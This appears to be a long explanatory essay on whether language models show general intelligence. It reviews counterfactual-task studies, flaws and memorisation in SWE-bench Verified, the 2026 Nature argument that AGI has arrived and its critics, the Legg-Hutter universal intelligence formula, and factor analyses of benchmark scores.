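Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 was barely better than chance once the pieces had been moved. On most of the other tasks it stayed above chance, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence of some transferable ability. They also found that models that scored higher on the usual versions generally scored higher on the changed ones. They therefore conclude that the models both reason and recite, in proportions that vary from task to task.

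Misunderstanding the new rules could explain part of GPT-4's drop in addition, but not most of it. When Wu and colleagues asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, GPT-4 got 90% right. It is harder to rule out that the new bases are just more difficult, because people might also find base 9 harder than base 10. However, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 (60% and 74%), which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11 (39% and 57%), which are rare. Base 8 isn't obviously easier than base 9, but people write about it more.

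Removing the horn from Bubeck's unicorn was a good test, because a memorized drawing would not have been enough to pass it. But GPT-4 struggled to draw a recognizable unicorn when Wu and colleagues asked for one upside down or on its side. Someone who could picture the animal and translate the picture into code could probably do both. GPT-4 had part of that ability, and the horn test alone could not show which part.

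In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted where language models would fail based on how they are trained. The models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, so they should do better when a task is common online and when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood has no bearing on which answer is right. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks, including shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

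The prompt gave the size of the shift and an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. Those three shifts are the most common online, because 1 is the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and 13 is a convention on message boards. When "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". A tester who tried only a shift of 3 would have concluded that GPT-4 can decode shift ciphers in general.

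The second prediction held as well. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when they were ordinary sentences, but only 13% when they were scrambled words such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Nobody could guess a sentence like that, so GPT-4 must have done some decoding to get 13% right. It seems to have decoded unreliably and filled the gaps with probable text, which helps only if the message is probable.

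The three studies tested models that developers have since replaced, so their percentages are not estimates for the models of 2026. The 2026 results on constructed languages suggest that the question the studies raised is still open. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief stories and beat them at understanding irony. The review warns that GPT-4's training data probably included the stories, and reports that models sometimes fail on reworded versions.

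Ullman expected later models to pass his altered stories, but he did not think this would settle whether they had the ability. Developers can train on any published set of variations, so he refused to supply a program for generating more. He also argues that people can reasonably judge a mind by the process behind its answers as well as by the answers. Philosophers have made the same point with imaginary machines that look up every reply. A defender of the models could fairly complain that no success would satisfy Ullman. But the worry about training applies only to variations that a developer could have seen. Passing a new set, written after training by someone who kept the rules private, would be much better evidence.

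### When a failure is misleading

A wrong answer can also have more than one explanation. Linguists distinguish *competence*, what someone is able to do, from *performance*, what they do on a given occasion. A tired accountant who adds a column wrongly has not lost the ability to add. Wu and colleagues apply this distinction to people, who they suspect could do all the changed tasks given enough time. It also applies to their GPT-4 results, where including 16 worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88% without further training. The first figure therefore greatly understated what the model could do, although accuracy in base 10 was still higher, at almost 100%.

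The transparent-bag story may be a similar case. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story one step at a time to find where models go wrong. Their results suggest that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is inside. This could be a gap in knowledge about transparent containers rather than about beliefs. The 2026 review describes later work in which spelling out such implications corrected many of the errors.

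It is debatable how far this excuses the models' failures. Working out what Sam knows from what she can see is arguably part of theory of mind, and Ullman cites evidence that young children can do it. A tester who tells the model that Sam recognizes the popcorn, to avoid a misleading failure, does some of the reasoning for it, so the model may pass without being able to make that inference itself. Testing the inference about transparent containers separately, in a story where nobody's beliefs matter, would help to show which ability is missing.

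Failures can also come from the scoring. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects that AI developers widely used to measure progress. A model changes the code to fix a described problem, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems, three engineers per problem, to remove faulty ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

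OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them (about 82). Some tests required details that the description left out. One required a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description did not include.

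The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems in the audit. Still, 82 problems are about 16% of the 500, so a perfect programmer who failed all 82 would score roughly 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%. The remaining 19% therefore largely reflected faults in the test rather than what AI could not yet program.

The same benchmark also gave models credit they had not earned. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

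To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, over as many as 15 turns per problem. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not leaked too much in the cases that looked like strong contamination. All three models could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. For instance, given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact correction to a rule for valid usernames.

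The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to drop the benchmark, since contamination can make rivals look better. This possible motive is a reason to check the evidence, and OpenAI published enough examples for others to do so, including one that is evidence of contamination in its own model.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The models may have become much better at programming, or the tasks may have entered their training data, and the pass rate alone doesn't show which.

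## From many abilities to general intelligence: the argument from the best explanation

Careful sampling and well-designed tests could show that a model really can program, prove theorems and follow a story. Whether those abilities add up to general intelligence is a separate question. Bubeck's team answered it through their definition of intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) instead argue from a record of varied successes that AGI has arrived. The four, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist at the University of California, San Diego, published the paper in *Nature* in February 2026. It is the strongest recent argument of this kind.

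### The five premises

They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Such a system needs breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. According to Erika Johnson, who described the article for the university, it does not have to be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or surpass people. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

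1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. People infer it in one another from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines the same way.
3. This takes no single test or exact threshold, because evidence accumulates and people can recognize clear cases without one.
4. Language models behave comparably to people, both in ordinary conversation and at the level of experts.
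5. General intelligence is the best explanation of this behaviour.

The last premise makes the argument an *inference to the best explanation*, as Vannacci points out in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*. A homeowner makes this kind of inference when she finds droppings in the kitchen and a hole in the cereal box, hears scratching behind the wall, and concludes that she has a mouse. None of the clues proves it, but a mouse explains them better than anything else she can think of.

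Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers:

| Tier | What it requires | Do the best models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not required, since few humans would meet it |

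The definition and the fifth premise are hard to reconcile. If general intelligence is just the ability to do almost all human tasks, it can't also explain why a model does them. A property that explains the successes would need a definition other than a list of tasks. The article relies on both ideas of general intelligence, and several objections to the article work against only one of them.

### Humans as the standard

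Some psychologists, such as Gopnik, deny that even humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues call this view coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that this discussion has made little reference to research on human intelligence testing. Chen gave Johnson a more careful version of the conclusion: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". Gopnik could accept that sentence and conclude that neither humans nor LLMs have general intelligence.

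The article also attributes the first premise to Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing asked "Can machines think?" and proposed the imitation game, a test of whether a machine could pass as human in a typed conversation. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is not convinced that Turing believed in general intelligence. The word "intelligence" occurs only once in Turing's paper after the title. Turing did have an exact idea of generality, but it concerned computation. A universal Turing machine can do whatever any other Turing machine can do if given a description of that machine.

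This difference matters for an earlier defence of the same conclusion. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares language models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by today's standards, but it was a general-purpose machine because programmers could give it loops and conditional instructions. The comparison shows that a machine can be general and still have many faults. But engineers could establish ENIAC's generality from the instructions it could follow, without trying it on hundreds of problems. Nobody has a comparable proof for cognitive tasks, so defenders of AGI claims have to rely on behaviour.

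The third premise is most convincing for things that resemble the clear cases. A person clearly has general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, but a language model isn't much like either. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* imagines aliens who come to Earth and whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. Some people insist that this is a game because it is a form of play, and others insist that it isn't because it involves no choices. "Game" never had a precise definition, and nobody needed one until the aliens arrived. Similarly, people have managed without a threshold for general intelligence because they mostly applied the term to each other. Whether the term needs a definition now depends on what people want to use it for.

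The evidence for the fourth premise is uneven. ChatGPT can write a sonnet on demand, a task that Turing proposed, as Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) notes. In March 2025 another team at San Diego found that people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, a much higher rate than for actual humans. A perfect imitation of a person would be judged human only as often as real people are, so the higher score suggests that the judges relied on signs that don't reliably separate people from machines. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus note in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that an older chatbot, Eugene Goostman, reportedly passed a Turing test through superficial conversational tricks and the judges' gullibility.

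The expert tier is much harder to reach by tricks, but we can infer less about a model's other abilities from an olympiad gold medal than we could about a teenager's. Models can have one ability without others that usually accompany it in people, as GPT-4 showed by writing proofs in verse but failing at Sudoku. Chen and colleagues say that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models have already provided. That is true, but a short conversation with a stranger is no longer weak evidence once we take into account what we already know about humans.

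It also matters whether one system did all these things. GPT-4.5 took part in the Turing test, whereas the gold-medal result in mathematics that a defender cites on Leiter Reports came from an enhanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini. Abilities spread across different systems don't show that any one of them is generally intelligent. A single recent model might well manage both tiers, but to support the premise, someone would have to test that model on all of it.

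### Bodies, goals, learning and mistakes

Chen and colleagues answer several objections by separating what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have. For example, they see the demand for a body as an "anthropocentric bias", arguing that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and this did not diminish his intelligence.

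Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds this puzzling because Chen and colleagues' own definition is anthropocentric. It measures a system by the tasks a human can do, and some of these involve controlling a body. The alien might be intelligent and still not meet it. Chen and colleagues could fix this by limiting the definition to tasks a person can do through text, but they would then be claiming less. Whether the remaining tasks are still "almost all" would also depend on how one counts them.

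Will Conner adds in the same discussion that Hawking did have a body. He also points out that people who think intelligence needs a body don't usually mean a human one, since many of them call some molluscs intelligent. As he understands it, their reason is that a generally intelligent system must get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. This is a better objection, but it applies more to a chatbot than to an AI agent. The agent that submitted an app to Apple got feedback whenever it checked on the review.

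Conner's main complaint is about goals. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively. Chen and colleagues concede that language models do not form independent goals, but they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when consulted and would count as intelligent if its answers were accurate. Conner says he would ask a student for significantly more argument than this. He has a point, because the example shows at most that a system without goals of its own can be intelligent, not that it can be *generally* intelligent.

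A commenter on Leiter Reports develops the objection by arguing that nobody has specified the task in a new, open-ended situation, so a system that can cope with any situation has to work out what is worth doing. If the user always decides this, some of the generality belongs to the user. Another commenter replies that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals and return to them after reaching a dead end. This commenter thinks companies avoid giving their models more independence because unpredictable goals would be a safety risk.

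Subgoals don't fully answer the objection, since they serve a task that someone else chose. But it isn't obvious that choosing one's own goals is part of intelligence. An accountant who does only what her boss assigns can be as intelligent as a colleague who leaves to start a firm. The accountant could have started a firm too, though, and the disagreement is about whether her intelligence would be less general if she couldn't have.

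Critics also point out that children learn concepts from a few examples, whereas language models need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues answer that someone who took ten years to become a chess master is as good a player as someone who took one. This is right about chess, but some definitions of general intelligence include learning efficiently. The philosopher Elisa Freschi also objects on Daily Nous that the difference in data is too large for the chess comparison. She thinks that a baby recognizes a pattern, while a model depends on sheer quantity. If she is right, the amount of data is evidence that babies and models learn in different ways, even where they perform equally well.

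The last of these replies concerns hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods confidently. Chen and colleagues note that humans also have false memories and cognitive biases, and often assert the resulting errors with confidence. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) similarly points out that a teacher who marks a student's inference as incorrect does not conclude that the student made no inference. So mistakes alone do not rule out thinking or intelligence.

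Errors can still be evidence of how a system works. Freschi says that models make completely different kinds of mistakes from people. Another commenter suggests that a philosophy professor could say roughly where her answers might be weak and would tend to err there, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a related experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. They often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently even when told that the evidence was uncertain. This is one task, with models from 2025 or earlier, but it shows how comparing errors can reveal a difference that comparing correct answers would miss.

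### The look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the definition in comments on both blogs. He argues that a large enough look-up table could do any task that consists of reading and typing, and that nobody would call the table intelligent. Ned Block described the best-known machine of this kind in 1981. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with exactly the same exchange and prints the next line. The machine would pass Turing's test, but the only intelligence involved would be the programmers'.

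Nobody could build the table. If each word had just ten sensible continuations, there would be 10^100 conversations of 100 words, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts that the table would be impossibly large but considers this beside the point. He is right if intelligence is being defined as a certain kind of behaviour, because a single imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

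An inference to the best explanation can survive the same counterexample. Although a hoaxer could plant droppings and play recordings of scratching, a mouse would still be the best explanation for what the homeowner found. Block's table could not fit in a data center, so it cannot be how a language model holds a conversation. Maudlin replies that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs doesn't have to be larger than the visible universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

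Some critics describe language models as retrieving answers from a massive table, a kind of view that *Against LLM reductionism* opposes. A partial table is a much more realistic rival explanation than Block's table. A model could combine a very large number of memorized templates with a few general procedures, which would fit Wu and colleagues' results for GPT-4. A list of successes would not show how much the model relied on each.

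### What the builders know

Maudlin's other objection is to the inference. A shopper in a grocery store can tell at a glance that an apple is real. If she learns that many people have been making fake fruit, and that the store may stock it, a glance is no longer enough. In Maudlin's view, we should treat a language model like the fruit in that store, because engineers built it to produce outputs that look intelligent. He calls this "proper confirmation-theoretic reasoning" and denies that it is bias.

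Suppose 99% of real apples and 90% of wax ones look right at a glance. In a store where one apple in 10,000 is wax, an apple that looks right has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being wax. In a store where half are wax, the chance is about 48%. The glance provides the same evidence in both stores, and only the starting odds differ. So Chen and colleagues can't simply apply the standard of evidence that works for people. But the shopper can also cut the apple open, and then the starting odds hardly matter. Maudlin says no output alone would persuade him that a system is intelligent. His fruit example supports that only if every unintelligent system that might have produced the output was about as likely to produce it as an intelligent one.

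Vannacci (2026) went further in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* that April. He argued that we attribute intelligence to people because nobody has another explanation for their behaviour, whereas the statistical optimization of token prediction (a token is a word or part of one) already sufficiently explains what language models do. In his view, establishing AGI would require showing that this mechanism cannot fully account for a model's behaviour.

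One difficulty is that knowing how engineers trained a model is different from knowing what it learned. A network trained to predict the last digits of sums could either memorize the sums or learn to carry. Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci acknowledges that the steps behind an output are hard to retrace, but thinks this makes the models complex rather than mysterious. His account of the mechanism is also incomplete. As a commenter on Leiter Reports points out, developers now train reasoning models extensively on problems with checkable answers, rewarding the chains of reasoning that lead to correct answers.

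Vannacci's argument faces a more basic difficulty, because a mechanism and intelligence can both explain the same behaviour. Suppose neuroscientists had traced every signal in Hawking's brain. They could have given a sufficient explanation of his lectures without mentioning intelligence, but nobody would have concluded that he had none. The argument therefore needs the further premise that token prediction is not itself a way of being intelligent.

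In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) compares AI to stage magic. However good Penn and Teller's show is, we know they are only simulating magic, because sleight of hand could never produce real magic. Feser argues that algorithms can only simulate intelligence, because they respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning. He considers it silly to ask which explanation fits the evidence better, since he takes the point to be conceptual.

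Feser takes the distinction between form and meaning from John Searle, who imagined a man who knows no Chinese and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The magic half of Feser's analogy works because everyone agrees that real magic would have to be supernatural and that sleight of hand isn't, but there is no such agreement about what intelligence requires. Nerve cells also respond to physical signals rather than meanings, and many philosophers think they are enough for intelligence. Feser defends his view at length in a book, but the analogy by itself assumes it.

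His criticism of the definition is stronger. If "cognitive" tasks are tasks that require intelligence, defining intelligence by them is circular. If they are just tasks that people happen to use intelligence for, a mere simulation of intelligence could do them too, and so meet the definition.

### Who moved the threshold?

Defenders of AGI claims often accuse critics of moving the threshold whenever a machine reaches it. The title of a 2024 blog post, *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, sums up the charge. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten expects an "intelligence of the gaps", in which "intelligence" means only what machines have not done yet. The charge has some merit, since machines beat the Winograd schemas and passed versions of Turing's test, yet few skeptics changed their minds. One computer-vision researcher who did become less certain wrote on Leiter Reports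 that AI systems already do things he would once have assumed required human intelligence.

But there can be good reasons to move a threshold. Many people thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, until chess programs showed that a fast search through possible moves was enough. After that, it would have been odd to keep using chess as a test of general intelligence. A change is more suspicious when the critic makes it only after seeing the result and cannot explain what was wrong with the old test.

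The charge also does not apply to some critics. A reader asked Feser whether any behaviour requires intelligence, so that computers will never show it. If his argument is only that algorithms cannot grasp meaning, he does not need to name one. Maudlin would not accept any behaviour as sufficient either. Neither has a behavioural threshold to move, but this also means that no survey of what models can do, however good, could persuade them.

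Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who also replied in *Nature*, direct the same charge at those who made it. They say that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that this meaning stayed broadly stable for many years before some people weakened it to mean good benchmark scores or the ability to do much economically useful work. But Gubrud's 1997 definition was about replacing people in industrial and military operations, so a definition based on work is as old as the term. The book that popularized the term, though, did require a system to learn to solve new problems, and defenders who leave this out ask for less than the book did.

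In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P.D. Magnus points out that Chen and colleagues' article argues that AI has general intelligence and then calls it AGI. The article distinguishes general intelligence from superintelligence, but many people use "AGI" for both, and to Magnus the word suggests something like Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. A reader who accepts that models have broad abilities at roughly human level may therefore come away believing a much stronger claim. Magnus would also answer the question in the article's title with both yes and no, because he regards human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities rather than one thing.

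### Naming the rivals first

The homeowner's conclusion would be more convincing if she had considered a rat and measured the droppings. Chen and colleagues do discuss rival explanations, including the stochastic parrot, which should fail on truly new problems. Their case would be stronger if, before looking at the results, they had listed the main rivals and, for each one, a task on which it predicts a different result from general intelligence. The criticisms suggest at least four such rivals.

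| Rival explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model recombines familiar solutions | It fails when a problem needs a method unlike any in its training data |
| The model has many separate skills | It fails when a task in one domain needs a skill from another and the prompt gives no hint |
| The model produces plausible text without weighing evidence | Its confidence stays high as the tester removes evidence |
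| The model knows only what people write down or depict | It fails when the answer depends on things people leave unrecorded |

A result is much stronger evidence if it contradicts one of these predictions. Olympiad problems are new each year, so a gold medal is good evidence against simple memorization. It is weaker evidence against the first rival in the table, because a familiar method can still solve a new problem. Novelty can also be hard to verify. A paper on the Erdős problems, quoted by a commenter on Leiter Reports, lists four problems for which people announced AI-assisted solutions as new, then found the solutions in the existing literature.

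The fourth rival explanation comes partly from Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog. Judges' written opinions give legal reasons, but he argues that some decisions depend on policy or political preference instead. A model trained on the opinions never sees those policy and political reasons, so it should decide cases the way a law student would, and Leiter says law professors have found that it does. The prediction is good because it specifies the direction of the error. But as another commenter replied, the error might reflect ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. A brilliant person who had read only the opinions would probably make the same error, so a fair test would compare the model with people who had read the same material.

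The statistician Gary Smith gave the leading models another test, asking them to draw a possum and label a given number of its body parts. According to a commenter, they drew the animal quite well but placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot, for example. The commenter's explanation was that children learn from experience where an animal's ears are, and hardly anyone writes it down. The computer-vision researcher blamed the way developers had attached image software to the language models. In early 2026, he predicted that models would probably pass the test within one to three years, but that current designs might be unable to extrapolate beyond their training data. The first prediction is specific enough to test, but testing the second requires someone to specify which results would count as extrapolation.

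## Three things "general" can mean: breadth, a common factor, and learning efficiency

A hotel employee who cooks, keeps the accounts and mends the boiler has *breadth*, or competence at many different tasks. If the employees who cook best also tend to be best at accounts and boilers, the staff's abilities have a *common factor*. An employee who has never seen a boiler but can learn to mend one in an afternoon has high *learning efficiency*. People call all three "general" ability, but one can occur without the others. The first employee may have needed ten years to learn her three jobs, and the common factor describes the staff as a group rather than any one employee.

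Arguments about AGI often switch between these meanings. Bubeck's team defined AGI by its broad capabilities, but counted learning from experience as one of them. Goertzel liked the name "AGI" because it recalled the general factor in psychology. Researchers have defined each meaning precisely, and a survey of one model is much better evidence for some kinds of generality than for others.

### Breadth

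Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, later worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a mathematical definition of breadth. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared psychologists' definitions and summarized what many of them share: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned this sentence into a formula:

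Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action |
| μ | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far |
| E | All environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
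| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in the environment, between 0 and 1 |
| K(μ) | The environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Suppose a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so the total never exceeds 1. Fair coins show exactly one head half the time, so an agent that always guesses "one" can expect 0.5, while an agent that guesses at random can expect about 0.33. If the coins are biased, an agent that notices the bias can do better than either. An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its expected totals over all environments, with each total multiplied by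 the environment's weight.

The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. After 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An environment that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 40.

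IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it. Even a crude program that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one scores higher than Deep Blue, because so many environments contain some pattern it can use.

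Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because finding K for an environment requires showing that no shorter program describes it. Some of the shorter programs may run forever, and no general method can identify them all. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can approach the true value, but we can never tell how close it has come. One way to estimate the score is to generate programs at random, test the agent in the environments they describe, and weight the results by program length.

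Legg and Hutter do not think a definition of intelligence has to be practical. They compare intelligence to randomness, which mathematicians also define in a way nobody can fully test. If randomness meant passing a particular list of tests, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should keep the ideal definition and look for better tests. Similarly, if AGI were defined by a fixed list of tasks, a system might pass them all without having general intelligence.

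More seriously, K depends on the "reference machine" that runs the programs, which in effect sets the programming language. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple, but say that nobody has found an elegant solution. So even this definition, which covers every computable environment, requires someone to decide how much each one counts.

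*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes relating intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. Preferring simple explanations is indeed different from deciding that success in simple environments matters more. One of Legg and Hutter's environments, which rewards the agent for alternating between "up" and "down", takes so few bits to describe that the formula would give it vastly more weight than all of medicine. Legg and Hutter also say they do not know how well a human would score, because much of the brain is specialized for processing information from human senses.

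François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI tests, sees this specialization as a reason to abandon a universal scale. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, but even the fittest athlete could not survive on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet concludes that breadth only makes sense within a chosen scope, and that for AI the sensible scope is the tasks that matter to humans.

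A survey most directly shows breadth in this human sense. GPT-4's results in law, coding and verse show that it was much broader than Deep Blue. To say how broad it was, researchers would need to choose which range of tasks to count and how much weight to give each kind, then draw a sample from that range.

### A common factor

Psychologists who speak of general intelligence usually mean something statistical. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the simplest model of this pattern has a single factor:

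score of person i on test j = (loading of test j) × (factor of person i) + error

When every test is rescaled to have the same average and spread, a test's loading is its correlation with the factor. The square of the loading is the share of the test's variance (the differences among people's scores) that the factor accounts for. If the errors are unrelated, two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

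In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for a common factor in language models. They started with 3,862 models listed on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results, and removed close copies until 591 remained. Their 12 tests came from familiar benchmarks and covered reasoning, mathematics, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and health.

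The models' scores on all the tests correlated positively with each other, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Among people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. But a single factor did not fit the models' scores well, and neither did a general factor with four separate abilities beneath it, which Ilić and Gignac had expected to find. They settled on a general factor plus a weaker one for knowledge and reading, and allowed for extra similarity between three pairs of tests.

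Part of the difference from humans may come from the tests. Benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions, which makes scores very consistent, and models do not get tired. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The battery also included no spatial tests, and similar tests produce similar scores.

Ilić and Gignac call what they found "artificial general ability" because they are not sure that it is intelligence. It could be *achievement*, meaning expertise that comes from training. They cite a proposal that the psychologist Douglas Detterman made after IBM's Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, to test such machines with new IQ tests written by experts on human intelligence. Engineers could add data and programs to suit the easier version of the test, as they had for the quiz, but the harder version would allow no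 such additions. Developers are not supposed to train models on benchmark questions, so Ilić and Gignac think one could argue that the models partly meet the harder standard. But they add that AI systems often have trouble applying what they have learned to new situations, and they leave the question open.

Other analyses disagree about how strong the factor is and whether there is only one.

| Study | Data | Result |
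|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | General factor with 65.6% of the variance, plus a weaker factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | One factor with 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | One factor with 90% |

The 90% is the least reliable of these figures because it comes from so few models and tests. The same paper reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a hard test of knowledge. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they interpret as reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. Each factor had a different relationship to model size, and the researchers warn that changing a model to improve one ability might weaken another.

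Even a very strong factor would not show that the models have a general ability. Large cities have more dentists, cinemas and bus stops than small ones, so these numbers correlate strongly across cities. A single factor could account for most of the variance, but it would largely reflect population rather than any effect of one service on another. Language models also differ enormously in scale. A model with more *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), more training data and more computing power may do better at everything, even if it learns each skill separately.

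Ilić and Gignac's results provide some support for this explanation. The general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, and most of the gains came below about 10 billion parameters. Parameter count leaves most of the variance unexplained, but they had no figures for training data, which also depends on scale. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) makes the related point that recent work on such statistical models suggests their hidden variables are not causes in the strict sense.

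A common factor also cannot show how close any model is to human ability. Suppose three models score 10%, 20% and 30% on every test. One factor accounts for all the differences between them, yet the best model gets most of the questions wrong. If every model lacks some ability, they all score zero on a test of it. That test has no variance, so it can't be correlated with the others, and researchers would have to leave it out of the analysis. The factor can therefore look perfectly general even when no model can do something that every child can do.

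Ilić and Gignac discuss a proposal that "AGI" should refer to the pattern of correlations, in which case weak systems could have it as well as strong ones. Psychologists similarly use "general intelligence" for people of all abilities, but most people mean something very different by AGI.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, is a well-known attempt to put all language models on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests, including old models that score zero on today's hardest benchmarks. Their formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

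score = σ(α × (C − D))

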